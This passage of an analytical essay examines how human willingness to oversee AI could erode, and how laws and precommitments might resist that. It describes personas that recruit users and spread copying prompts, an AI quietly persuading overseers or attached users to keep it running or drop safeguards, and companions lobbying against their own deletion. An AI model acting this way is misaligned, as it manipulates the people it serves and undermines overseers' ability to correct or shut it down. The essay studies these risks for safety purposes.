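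If the managers treat this as good news and cut monitoring by another fifth each year, their estimate falls to about 1.02% after three cuts and 0.82% after four. With the other figures at their starting values, oversight stops being worth its cost once p drops below 1%, so the managers would end oversight after the fourth cut.

A manager can correct the mistake by dividing the 16 warnings by 0.8, the share of transcripts that the company read, which gives 20 again. This works only if the company reads a random sample and somebody still remembers to do the division. Monitoring also depends on engineers who know the tools. Once they have left, restarting monitoring costs more than continuing it would have, which raises c for any manager who reconsiders.

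The loop can also strengthen oversight. A company that looks harder for problems finds more of them, as Anthropic did when it searched its past test runs for break-ins, and those findings are a reason to fund more monitoring.

### Gradual disempowerment

The broadest argument of this kind concerns whole societies. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that humanity could permanently lose its influence over the future without any sudden jump in AI capabilities or any AI system trying to seize power. Their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

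1. Economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well at present.
2. People keep them that way partly on purpose, by voting and by choosing what to buy. The systems also serve people because they can't run without human work and thought.
3. AI that replaces this work and thought weakens both kinds of influence.
4. Where the systems already reward things that are bad for people, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively.
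5. The systems affect one another, so trouble in one spreads to the rest.
6. If they all drift far enough, people will be unable to command resources or change outcomes, and perhaps unable to survive.

In the economy, about 60% of US output goes to labour, and consumer spending accounts for about 70% of output. If AI does the work, most people lose their wages, their power as customers and their power to strike. In culture, harmful ideas have always needed living people to hold and spread them, which limited the damage. An ideology that AI systems create and spread could flourish even while it ruined its human followers. States have needed citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues point to countries that live on oil revenue, and so depend less on their citizens, as a partial preview of what could happen if AI filled these roles.

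Repairing one system can put more strain on another. For example, a government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. Citizens would then depend on the state for their living when the state had stopped depending on them.

Much of this is a loss of capacity, since people could badly want control and still have no leverage. But competition could weaken the will too. Kulveit and colleagues expect decision-makers who resist handing work to AI to be replaced by those who don't, so a society's will to control AI could decline even if nobody changed their mind. Suppose careful and careless firms each start with half of an industry, and no manager's views change. If the careful firms grow by 5% a year and the careless ones by 10%, the careful firms will have about 28% of the industry after 20 years.

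The weakest part of the argument is its mostly general account of how strong these incentives are. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) also objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted technological progress. Given the pace of progress in 2026, that assumption looks safer for the next few years than for the next fifty.

### Whether good advisers would prevent it

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critical essay, doubts that people with well-aligned AI would let everyone lose power. A few dozen people control the leading states and AI companies. If alignment is solved, they can ask a truthful and extremely capable assistant where their present course leads, and it will tell them that they are about to lose power. They have every selfish reason to listen, and there are few enough of them to strike a deal. Humans would also still own the capital, so they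 would receive the income from AI. The author thinks most people could well lose their influence this way, but that a small group of humans would end up very powerful. Everyone losing power despite solved alignment seems to the author about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

This is a strong objection to the claim that all of humanity would lose control, but it is less reassuring for everyone outside the few dozen.

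It also assumes that leaders ask for advice and are able to follow it. Governments have had good scientific advice about climate change for decades and have acted on only some of it. David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, similarly argues in an interview with Wiblin that even a personal AI perfectly aligned with its user doesn't stop a competitive race to the bottom. One organisation might ask its AI to make it as powerful as possible, while a rival adds the condition that humans must stay in charge. If the condition slows the rival a lot and the winner takes everything, the rival will lose despite good advice. If the condition slows it only a little, or both organisations can survive, the rival can accept the disadvantage. The disagreement depends largely on how much human control disadvantages a competitor, and nobody has measured that for AI much more capable than today's.

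Advice can also change the person who takes it. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) models an AI that can only talk. In the model, following the AI's advice makes a person give it more weight later, and they don't feel this as a loss. The model counts the benefits of good advice, so someone with a benevolent adviser may be better off overall. But they would be less able to manage if a worse adviser replaced it.

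People may not choose the most truthful adviser either. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that the user might end up with false beliefs, or hand over value judgments and personal decisions. Even the most common kind of severe case appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. In separate data from users who gave feedback, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, for reasons the researchers couldn't determine. Users also gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. A company that trains its models on such ratings could unintentionally make them worse advisers.

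The critical essay uses pressures like these to build its own best case that gradual disempowerment could happen. The scenario has about 20 leading AI companies and hundreds of smaller ones, and people who let AI systems pursue their own ends get ahead of people who don't. Those who get ahead take up AI rights and successionism because these justify what they are already doing, and they stop caring what happens in 20 years. Advisers who could warn people exist, but most people no longer want to hear from them. They prefer assistants that play down the danger, so companies sell flattering ones and spend less on finding out what people are losing. The essay's author found this version more convincing than expected.

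### Personas that recruit their users

Unlike older technologies, AI systems can argue for themselves. A language model can adopt a persona, a character it keeps up across conversations, and people close and forget the personas they feel nothing for. In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Kulveit observes that without moderation, the personas that spread are those that get resources from people by claiming to be conscious, forming bonds or arousing protective instincts.

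Adele Lopez looked through hundreds, perhaps thousands, of Reddit accounts and documented many such cases in *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025). She found almost none from before January 2025 and a sudden rise that April, mostly among users of GPT-4o. A typical user announced that their chatbot had "awakened" and began posting on its behalf. Many then shared prompts meant to produce similar personas in other people's chatbots, or files that would let a persona continue on another company's model. Some published manifestos or campaigned for AI rights. When Lopez tried a few of the prompts on a newer model, about half worked.

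She thought many of the cases were fairly harmless and that some personas had helped their users, in one instance by preventing a suicide. But most seemed harmful to her, mainly because they reinforced false beliefs. Her search can't measure how common the pattern was, because people who post manifestos are much easier to find than people who don't.

*Persona Parasitology*, a follow-up essay from early 2026, argues that a pattern of text is what spreads and that the persona is more like a symptom of it, so the personas' behavior doesn't show that they were plotting. A persona can be sincere and kind and still belong to a pattern that spreads by exploiting people. Personas that seem to suffer, or really do, might spread better, so a moving plea is weak evidence of whether a persona is suffering. The essay predicted that distinct strains, each suited to a different way of spreading, would appear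 by late 2026. By its account, finding uniformity instead would count against the theory.

Concern for AI systems can also lead people to oppose controlling them. A reader commenting on *Persona Parasitology* opposes research on alignment and on corrigibility (an AI system's readiness to accept correction), arguing that companies would use it to make AI "more slavelike". This is one person's opinion, but a researcher who shared it would have a moral reason not to work on an off-switch.

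### How well AI persuades

The largest experiments on AI persuasion come from the UK AI Security Institute and several universities. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had people discuss a policy question by text with an AI system or a human, and measured how much their agreement changed on a 100-point scale. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved opinions by 8.3 points. AI moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did, and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers did.

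AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it supplies. Its replies averaged 294 words and came almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to the length and speed of human replies, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones.

Among the people the researchers could reach again five to ten months later, AI's influence had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. One conversation therefore does little lasting damage to a person's judgment, but an engineer who works with a model every day has a new conversation before the effect of the last one has faded.

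*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) found that a short conversation with AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another. The effect was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. An AI system trying to stay switched on might therefore quickly persuade users who were already fond of it, as many were of GPT-4o, to act on its behalf.

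Smaller or narrower studies point the same way:

- In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), chatbots shifted moral judgments by 0.74 to 1.58 standard deviations, and the shift was larger two weeks later. The study had only 53 participants, so these figures are probably too high.
- In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), about 61% of people chose a sponsored book in the most persuasive condition, when random choice would have given 20%.

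There is also some evidence of a simple defence. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that people changed their minds less if they had first read a short general warning that AI can be told to persuade.

None of these experiments tested whether an AI could talk a trained overseer out of a safeguard. The participants were paid to chat, had little at stake, and in most cases had no professional duty to be suspicious. Overseers might be much harder to persuade, but newer models might also be more persuasive than the ones in these studies.

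### Why a misaligned system would gain

An AI system whose goals differ from its developers' can gain more freedom either by defeating a safeguard, for example by disabling a monitor, or when people remove the safeguard themselves. Defeating a safeguard is risky because a failed attempt is evidence against the system, and even a successful one may leave traces. If the company instead cancels its monitoring contract, there is no tampering to detect.

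*The Veto Variable* (2026) treats human override as an obstacle for an AI system, whatever its goal. A system whose goal is to cure diseases and one whose goal is to hoard computing power would both have an easier time if nobody could interrupt them. Both would therefore benefit if people became less willing to interrupt.

An AI system could weaken people's will to keep it under control just by being useful and pleasant, and by answering questions about its own safety with true but selective facts. Monitors that look for hacking or sabotage wouldn't flag any of this. The system might not need to intend the effect, since training on users' approval can be enough to make its answers more reassuring.

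However, waiting is risky for an AI system. Its developer may retrain or replace it within months, so a system that cares about its present goals may not have time to wait for human vigilance to fade. The will to control AI may also recover, as it seemed to after the attack on Hugging Face. There is no publicly known case of an AI system deliberately trying to weaken its overseers' resolve, but a successful attempt would be hard to distinguish from good service.

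A well-aligned system might also correctly say that a safeguard is unnecessary. Treating every such statement as manipulation would throw away useful advice, so it makes more sense to check the claim against evidence the system didn't supply.

### Where the pressures oppose each other

Unlike in the example with four small changes, the pressures often don't all push against the same safeguard. Concern for AI welfare leads Bradley and Saad to favour delay, which accelerationists oppose. Andreessen wants machines to work for people, which is hard to reconcile with AI rights. Companies have conflicting incentives, because a chatbot that seems to care keeps customers, but one that claims to suffer embarrasses the company. Kulveit notes that developers often train or instruct their models to deny being conscious.

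The likely sides change with the measure. The table is a judgment based on what each group says it wants.

| Measure | Likely to oppose it | Likely to accept or support it |
|---|---|---|
| Delay the next model by a year | Accelerationists, companies in a close race | People worried about AI welfare |
| Delete a dangerous model | People worried about AI welfare, attached users | Accelerationists who see AI as a tool |
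| Ban legal personhood for AI | People who want AI rights, some successionists | Companies that want to own and sell AI |

Some beliefs have opposing effects on the same person. Someone who thinks a chatbot is conscious may be more willing to defend its rights. But *AI and Consciousness* (2026) cites research in which people who attributed consciousness to an AI were less willing to follow its advice, perhaps because they trusted it less once it seemed to have human flaws.

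These conflicts make a single movement against control unlikely, but any particular safeguard is still vulnerable because people can block the same measure for incompatible reasons. For example, a company that objects to a test's cost and a researcher who objects to its cruelty could together end the test, even if they agree on nothing else.

### How many people have to give up

For some decisions, such as leaking a model's weights, one person is enough. Others, such as repealing a safety law, need a majority.

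Suppose nine people each have the same independent chance of giving up on control.

| Chance that each person gives up | At least one of nine does | At least five of nine do |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 61% | 0.09% |
| 30% | 96% | 10% |
| 50% | 99.8% | 50% |

If any one of the nine people can end control alone, a 10% chance that each will do so is already very dangerous, and the opinions of the other eight hardly matter. The pressures that matter most are then those that give a few people extreme views, such as successionism, or an intense attachment. If five must agree, a few extremists can achieve very little. Widespread mild pressures like complacency and cost become the greater danger, because they can make all nine slightly more willing to end control.

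The calculation for the majority depends heavily on the members deciding independently. If all nine ask the same AI system for advice, they may change their minds together. In the extreme case, where all of them give up or none does, a 10% chance for each person means a 10% chance of losing the majority, more than 100 times the figure in the table. A committee whose members rely on one adviser offers much less protection than an independent committee of the same size, particularly when the adviser is the system they are deciding about.

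## Binding decisions in advance, and telling erosion from a justified change of mind

People and institutions that expect to give in later can remove the tempting option in advance or make it harder to choose. The economist Thomas Schelling and the social theorist Jon Elster both studied this strategy, known as self-binding or precommitment.

Elster's *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979) takes its title from a case of removing an option. Ulysses wanted to hear the Sirens, whose song lured sailors to their deaths, so he had his crew tie him to the mast and told them to ignore any later order to free him. Schelling's example of attaching a penalty to an option is a Denver clinic that treated cocaine addiction. A doctor in treatment might write a letter to the state medical board confessing to drug use, and the clinic would mail it if a test found cocaine. The doctor could still take the drug, but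 would risk losing their career.

The same idea applies to the oversight of AI. Let x be the price of dropping a safeguard, such as a fine. The decider now keeps the safeguard while

p × e × L + x > c

In the earlier example, the decider's estimate of the danger drifted down to 0.8%, so the benefit of oversight fell to 4 while its cost stayed at 5. Any fine x above 1 would have preserved oversight. But if good evidence had lowered the estimate, the same fine would have preserved oversight that was no longer worth having. The waste is always less than x, because a decider who could save more than x by dropping oversight would pay the fine. Keeping the fine small therefore limits the waste, but also limits how much erosion the fine can resist.

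### How firmly different rules bind

| Binding | Who can undo it | How fast | Price of undoing it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company pledge | The company | Overnight | Criticism and lost trust | Several leading companies have weakened theirs |
| State law (SB 53) | California's lawmakers, or Congress by overriding it | Months or years | A public fight | In force |
| EU law (Article 14) | The EU's institutions together | 250 days, for a postponement | Long negotiations | Passed, but doesn't apply yet |
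| Licence needed before release | Lawmakers, or a regulator that approves too easily | One decision | Blame after an accident | No such licence for frontier models in the US or EU |
| Independent inspectors | Whoever hires or appoints them | When the contract ends | Suspicion | Proposed in Congress |
| Treaty | Each country, for itself | Often 3 to 12 months' notice | Rivals may leave too | None limits the most capable models |
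| Required off-switch | Lawmakers, or an operator who lets it decay | Possibly unnoticed | Fines, if anyone inspects it | Part of Article 14 |

Company pledges are the weakest of these, as Anthropic showed when it withdrew its general promise to pause. California's SB 53 makes them a little stronger. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains that the most advanced developers must publish safety frameworks, share their assessments of catastrophic risk and report critical safety incidents. The law took effect on 1 January 2026 and also protects whistleblowers.

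Under SB 53, California can fine a large developer that breaks its own published framework. But the developer may rewrite the framework at any time, if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law therefore discourages developers from breaking their commitments but does little to discourage them from changing those commitments. The fines are also small for a large developer. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* puts the maximum at $1 million per violation, which a company with $5 billion in annual revenue takes in within two hours.

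SlashGear's *How California Leads The Way* recounts that in 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill than SB 53, California's current AI safety law. The vetoed bill would have required shutoff switches and safety testing before release. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds the same pattern across US states, where the strictest bills failed and those that mirrored what companies already did became law. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* describes the case for SB 53's approach of starting with transparency and collecting evidence for later rules. That approach is sensible as long as people still want the later rules once the evidence has been collected.

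Article 14 of the EU's AI Act goes further by requiring oversight itself for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or score borrowers. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, an online edition of the amended law, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret and overrule its output, and halt the system with a "stop" button or similar control. When a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other biometric features, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border control.

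Article 14 also requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, a psychological weakness of a kind that laws rarely name. *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, by Laux and Ruschemeier, examines how unevenly the Act divides responsibility for this bias between providers and deployers. The provider has to make awareness possible, but the overseers usually work for the deployer, whose targets determine whether they have time to be sceptical. Since the bias persists despite training and instructions, awareness will probably help less than the stop button or the second person.

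None of this applies yet. The high-risk rules start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and on 2 August 2028 for systems built into products, according to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*. Article 14 also doesn't cover most of what happens inside an AI laboratory, because an agent that writes code or takes a hacking test isn't classed as high-risk just because it is powerful.

In the United States, the current proposals would bind the laboratories more directly. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a federal framework centred on a mandatory pre-release test by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the Commerce Department. But CAISI could not block a release, and if it missed a deadline, the developer could go ahead. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points out that the requirement would therefore be only as strong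 as CAISI's staffing.

The FRONTIER Act is stronger. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the version introduced in July would require the largest developers to hire a federally licensed, independent verification organisation that can see unredacted records at any time. Inspectors who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer the model to the Secretary of Commerce, who could then suspend its development, release or internal use. A company that disobeyed would face fines of up to $10 million per violation per day. The bill also provides for annual reports to Congress on the inspectors' independence, because inspectors who depend on a client for their income have a reason not to upset it.

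The House sent the bill to committee on 23 July (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported on 1 December that Trahan was reworking it and might proceed without her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte. If it doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January, someone will have to reintroduce it. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models. Both the July bill and the Senate draft would override state laws, so a federal statute could undo SB 53 without California's consent. Trahan's new version would override only state laws that are less strict.

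Unlike a national law, a treaty could bind rival countries at the same time, but treaties usually let members leave. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires only three months' notice. North Korea announced its withdrawal in January 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in October 2006. The notice period still has some value because it gives other countries time to respond before a member changes course.

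A required off-switch keeps an option open, which is almost the opposite of tying Ulysses to the mast. It makes stopping a system easier for people who already want to, but has no effect on those who don't. A regulator could instead require a switch that halts the system unless someone renews its permission every week. The system would then stop if people forgot to renew, though after a year without incident they might renew without checking it.

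### Rules still need people who care

Ulysses could rely on his crew, whose ears he had plugged with wax. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), Elster became more doubtful about applying the story to politics. He argued that people who write constitutions often aim to bind others, and that a society has nobody outside itself to hold it to its promises.

The EU's postponement supports him. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the Commission published its package of changes on 19 November 2025 and that the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026. That was six days before the main high-risk rules were originally due to apply. The Commission argued that the necessary technical standards were late, which is a legitimate reason to wait, but the EU still loosened its oversight duty before it applied to anyone.

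The Commission must propose such a change, and both the Parliament and the Council must agree to it. But all three hear the same complaints from the same companies, so they protect a rule much less than three independent institutions would.

Enforcement also depends on particular people. California's suit over the Hugging Face attack relies on general laws against public nuisance and unfair business practices. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. A determined official can therefore apply old laws to a new technology. But the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) adds that AI investment, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, helped turn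 the state's budget deficit into a surplus. A later attorney general might choose not to act against the industry for that reason.

Under the FRONTIER Act, officials would have to stay determined for months to keep a model suspended. A provisional emergency order would lapse after 45 days and a final one after 90, and the Secretary could renew a final order only with a fresh finding of danger. A year's suspension would take one provisional order and four final ones. If each final order had a 90% chance of surviving officials' doubts and the developer's legal challenges, the chance of the suspension lasting the year would be 0.9⁴, or about 66%.

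Elster's point shows that no rule can bind a society that has completely stopped caring. But most erosion is partial, and then a lot depends on what happens when nobody acts. Under OpenAI's proposal, an overworked agency that misses the deadline lets the model through, whereas under a licensing system the model is held back until the agency approves it. But a licensing regulator with a long queue will be under pressure to approve applications without reading them.

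The obstacles that protect a rule from repeal also make it hard to pass. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, quotes Obernolte calling the process "frustratingly slow". Anyone who wants binding rules therefore has to get them passed while concern is high, which is when people know least about what the rules should contain.

### Rules made in ignorance

A binding decision can lock in a mistake. If lawmakers in 2024 had required a human to approve every action of every AI agent, the law would now be mandating a worse safeguard than the automated check that could replace it, judging by Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands. Article 14 avoids this error by stating what overseers must be able to do and requiring measures that fit the risk.

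The FRONTIER Act's thresholds are more vulnerable. The bill would cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so a developer that learned to build an equally dangerous model with a tenth of the computing power might escape it. Officials could raise the thresholds, which would leave fewer models covered, but Trahan's office lists no power to lower them.

One common remedy is an expiry date. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) describes an earlier draft by Obernolte and Trahan in which the duties to publish safety plans and undergo audits would have ended after three years unless Congress renewed them. An expiry date removes good rules as automatically as bad ones. If the extra alarm after an incident halves every six months, as in the earlier example, only 1/64 of it would remain after three years, so Congress would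 vote on renewal with little of the concern that led it to pass the rules.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *A Blueprint for Federal AI Governance* proposes a plan that would expire after nine years and bar lowering safety standards below a level already set. The ban would prevent gradual weakening, but it would also keep a useless standard in place until the plan expired. A scheduled review, after which a rule continues unless lawmakers vote to change it, would protect better against erosion than an expiry date and make mistakes easier to correct than a ban on lowering standards.

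Lawmakers could also state in advance what evidence would justify loosening a rule. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) recommends something similar for AI agents, with approval requirements that relax as an agent demonstrates reliability. People who fix the standard of proof early can't lower it later to get the answer they want. They can still set it badly, for example by counting clean records on easy tasks as evidence of reliability.

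### When giving up control could be right

All these devices, and the word "erosion" itself, assume that people ought to keep control. Even someone who rejects the usual case for succession can find reasonable arguments that some handover of power could be right.

Some AI systems might deserve a share of power. If an AI were a moral patient that could reason about politics, a purely human government would rule it without giving it any say. Humans have often excluded other humans in this way and later regretted it. But sharing power with AI systems wouldn't require giving them all of it. They could have representatives, or a veto over certain experiments on them, while people kept the ability to stop a dangerous system.

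Human rule might also be worse than the alternative. An AI system that always obeys gives enormous power to whoever commands it, because it can replace the soldiers and officials who might refuse an order. Most of the danger from misaligned AI might pass once people had learned to align it, but the danger of people misusing an obedient system would recur. If the people in charge had a 1% chance each year of turning such a system against everyone else, the chance of this happening within a century would be about 63% (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

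This is a strong argument against AI that obeys its owner in everything, but a weaker one for AI that nobody can stop. An AI can refuse to help with a coup without having the power to prevent its own shutdown. Judges on a constitutional court, for comparison, can overrule a government, but people can eventually replace them and amend the constitution. An AI with a similar role would hold real power that people could take back.

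After long experience with AI, a later generation might choose to hand control to it. Nobody alive today has an obvious right to forbid that. But if people today give up control permanently, they make that choice for everyone who comes after them.

That is the main reason for an irreversible step to wait. Let g be the chance that a handover is right, G the gain if it is, M the loss if it isn't, and w the cost of waiting until people know. Handing over now is worth g × G − (1 − g) × M, while waiting and then handing over only if it is right is worth g × G − w. So waiting is better when

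w < (1 − g) × M

Suppose someone is 90% sure that a handover is right, with G at 100 and M at 300. Handing over now is worth 90 − 30 = 60 to them, so they have good reason to want it. They still do better by waiting, as long as the delay loses them less than 30.

Waiting brings no benefit if nobody uses the time to study the question. It can also be dangerous, because a tyrant with obedient AI could end humanity's freedom to choose as permanently as an AI takeover could. If that risk were high enough, w would exceed the limit and the argument would favour acting sooner. Even then, people could first try to spread control among more humans, which is easier to reverse.

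### Four tests

People can check AI systems less often without losing the will to control them. Casper and Mindermann cite Anthropic's finding that experienced users let agents act without approval more often but also interrupt them more. Those users may have found a better way to monitor agents. When people do give up some control, four questions help show whether they have good reason to.

*Was the choice informed?* People who misunderstand what they are giving up haven't really chosen to give it up. To make an informed choice, the public needs to see test results and incident reports, including those that companies would rather keep private. This is hardest when an AI's reasoning is so far beyond humans' that it can't explain its plans without leaving out something important. People could then judge the AI only by its record, and might have to accept that no fully informed choice was possible.

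*Did those affected have a say?* Someone who bears only a small part of a loss will take risks that the others who bear it would refuse. But future generations can't vote, and a national referendum leaves out foreigners who would bear the same risk. AI systems are the hardest case. If they count as affected and can copy themselves, giving each copy a vote could let them settle the question before humans had decided it, and giving them no vote assumes that their interests don't matter.

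*Can people reverse it?* A reversible mistake does much less harm, so a reversible step needs less support from the other tests. But as with the interest rates in the earlier example, a power that people can legally take back can be permanent in practice. A country that lets AI run its electricity grid could check whether it can still take over by having human engineers run the grid for a week every year. If they can't, the legal right to take back control isn't enough to make the step reversible.

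*Did the beliefs behind the choice arise independently of the AI and of those who profit?* If a trustworthy AI and an untrustworthy one would each convince 90% of users that it deserves power, users' conviction is no evidence of which kind they are using. This test is hard to apply when a belief is true but comes from a biased source. An AI company's researchers may know more than anyone else about its models, but they also own its shares. It is sensible to look for support from people and data with no such connection, and to treat the belief as unproven until that support is found.

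The fourth test applies equally to people who want to keep control. A company that sells AI labour profits from the belief that its systems have no claims of their own, and a government that uses AI for surveillance benefits from the belief that AI should always obey.

### An electorate and a laboratory

Suppose a country holds a referendum on giving AI companions a permanent right not to be switched off. During the campaign, millions of companions tell their users they are afraid of deletion, and the proposal wins with 58% of the vote.

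Emotion alone doesn't discredit this result. *Uncle Tom's Cabin* made many readers weep and rightly turned them against slavery. But those readers could check the novel against the testimony of people who had escaped slavery, whereas training shapes what an AI companion says about its own fear. Although the citizens had a say and a majority agreed, this looks like erosion because their information was poor, much of their belief came from the AI systems that stood to gain, and the right was permanent.

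Delay would help, as in Sweden, where parliament must approve the same constitutional change twice, with a general election in between. In the persuasion experiments described earlier, most of the effect of a single conversation faded within five to ten months, so a second vote a year later would filter out some passing emotion. A second vote would do less to counter companions that made the same plea every evening, unless the companies stopped them from campaigning. If a well-informed majority still wanted the right after that, and could repeal it later, people who called the result erosion would mostly be expressing disagreement with the voters.

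Suppose thirty researchers at an AI company have studied a model for three years. They conclude that it is wiser and kinder than any government, and they plan to release it from all control. They are better informed than the voters, but their plan fails three of the four tests. Nobody else affected has a say, nobody could undo the release, and much of the evidence comes from the model's own behaviour, which the model could have adjusted to please them.

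The researchers might answer that they are right and that the public would refuse out of ignorance. That is possible, but another group of thirty, equally sincere about a much worse model, would give the same answer, and outsiders couldn't tell the two groups apart. Knowing more than the public is a reason for the researchers to publish what they know and argue for it. Even an emergency wouldn't change much, because if soldiers were about to seize the model for a dictator, the researchers could shut it down or, at worst, delete it, without putting it in charge of anyone.

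A legislature could write the tests into law before anyone faces such a decision. It could require an independent inquiry and two votes, with an election between them, before any permanent transfer of power to an AI system. This would bind later generations to a procedure but leave the decision to them. The law would restrain the thirty researchers only if it also prevented any small group from releasing a model on its own, and someone would still have to inspect the company to make sure it complied.
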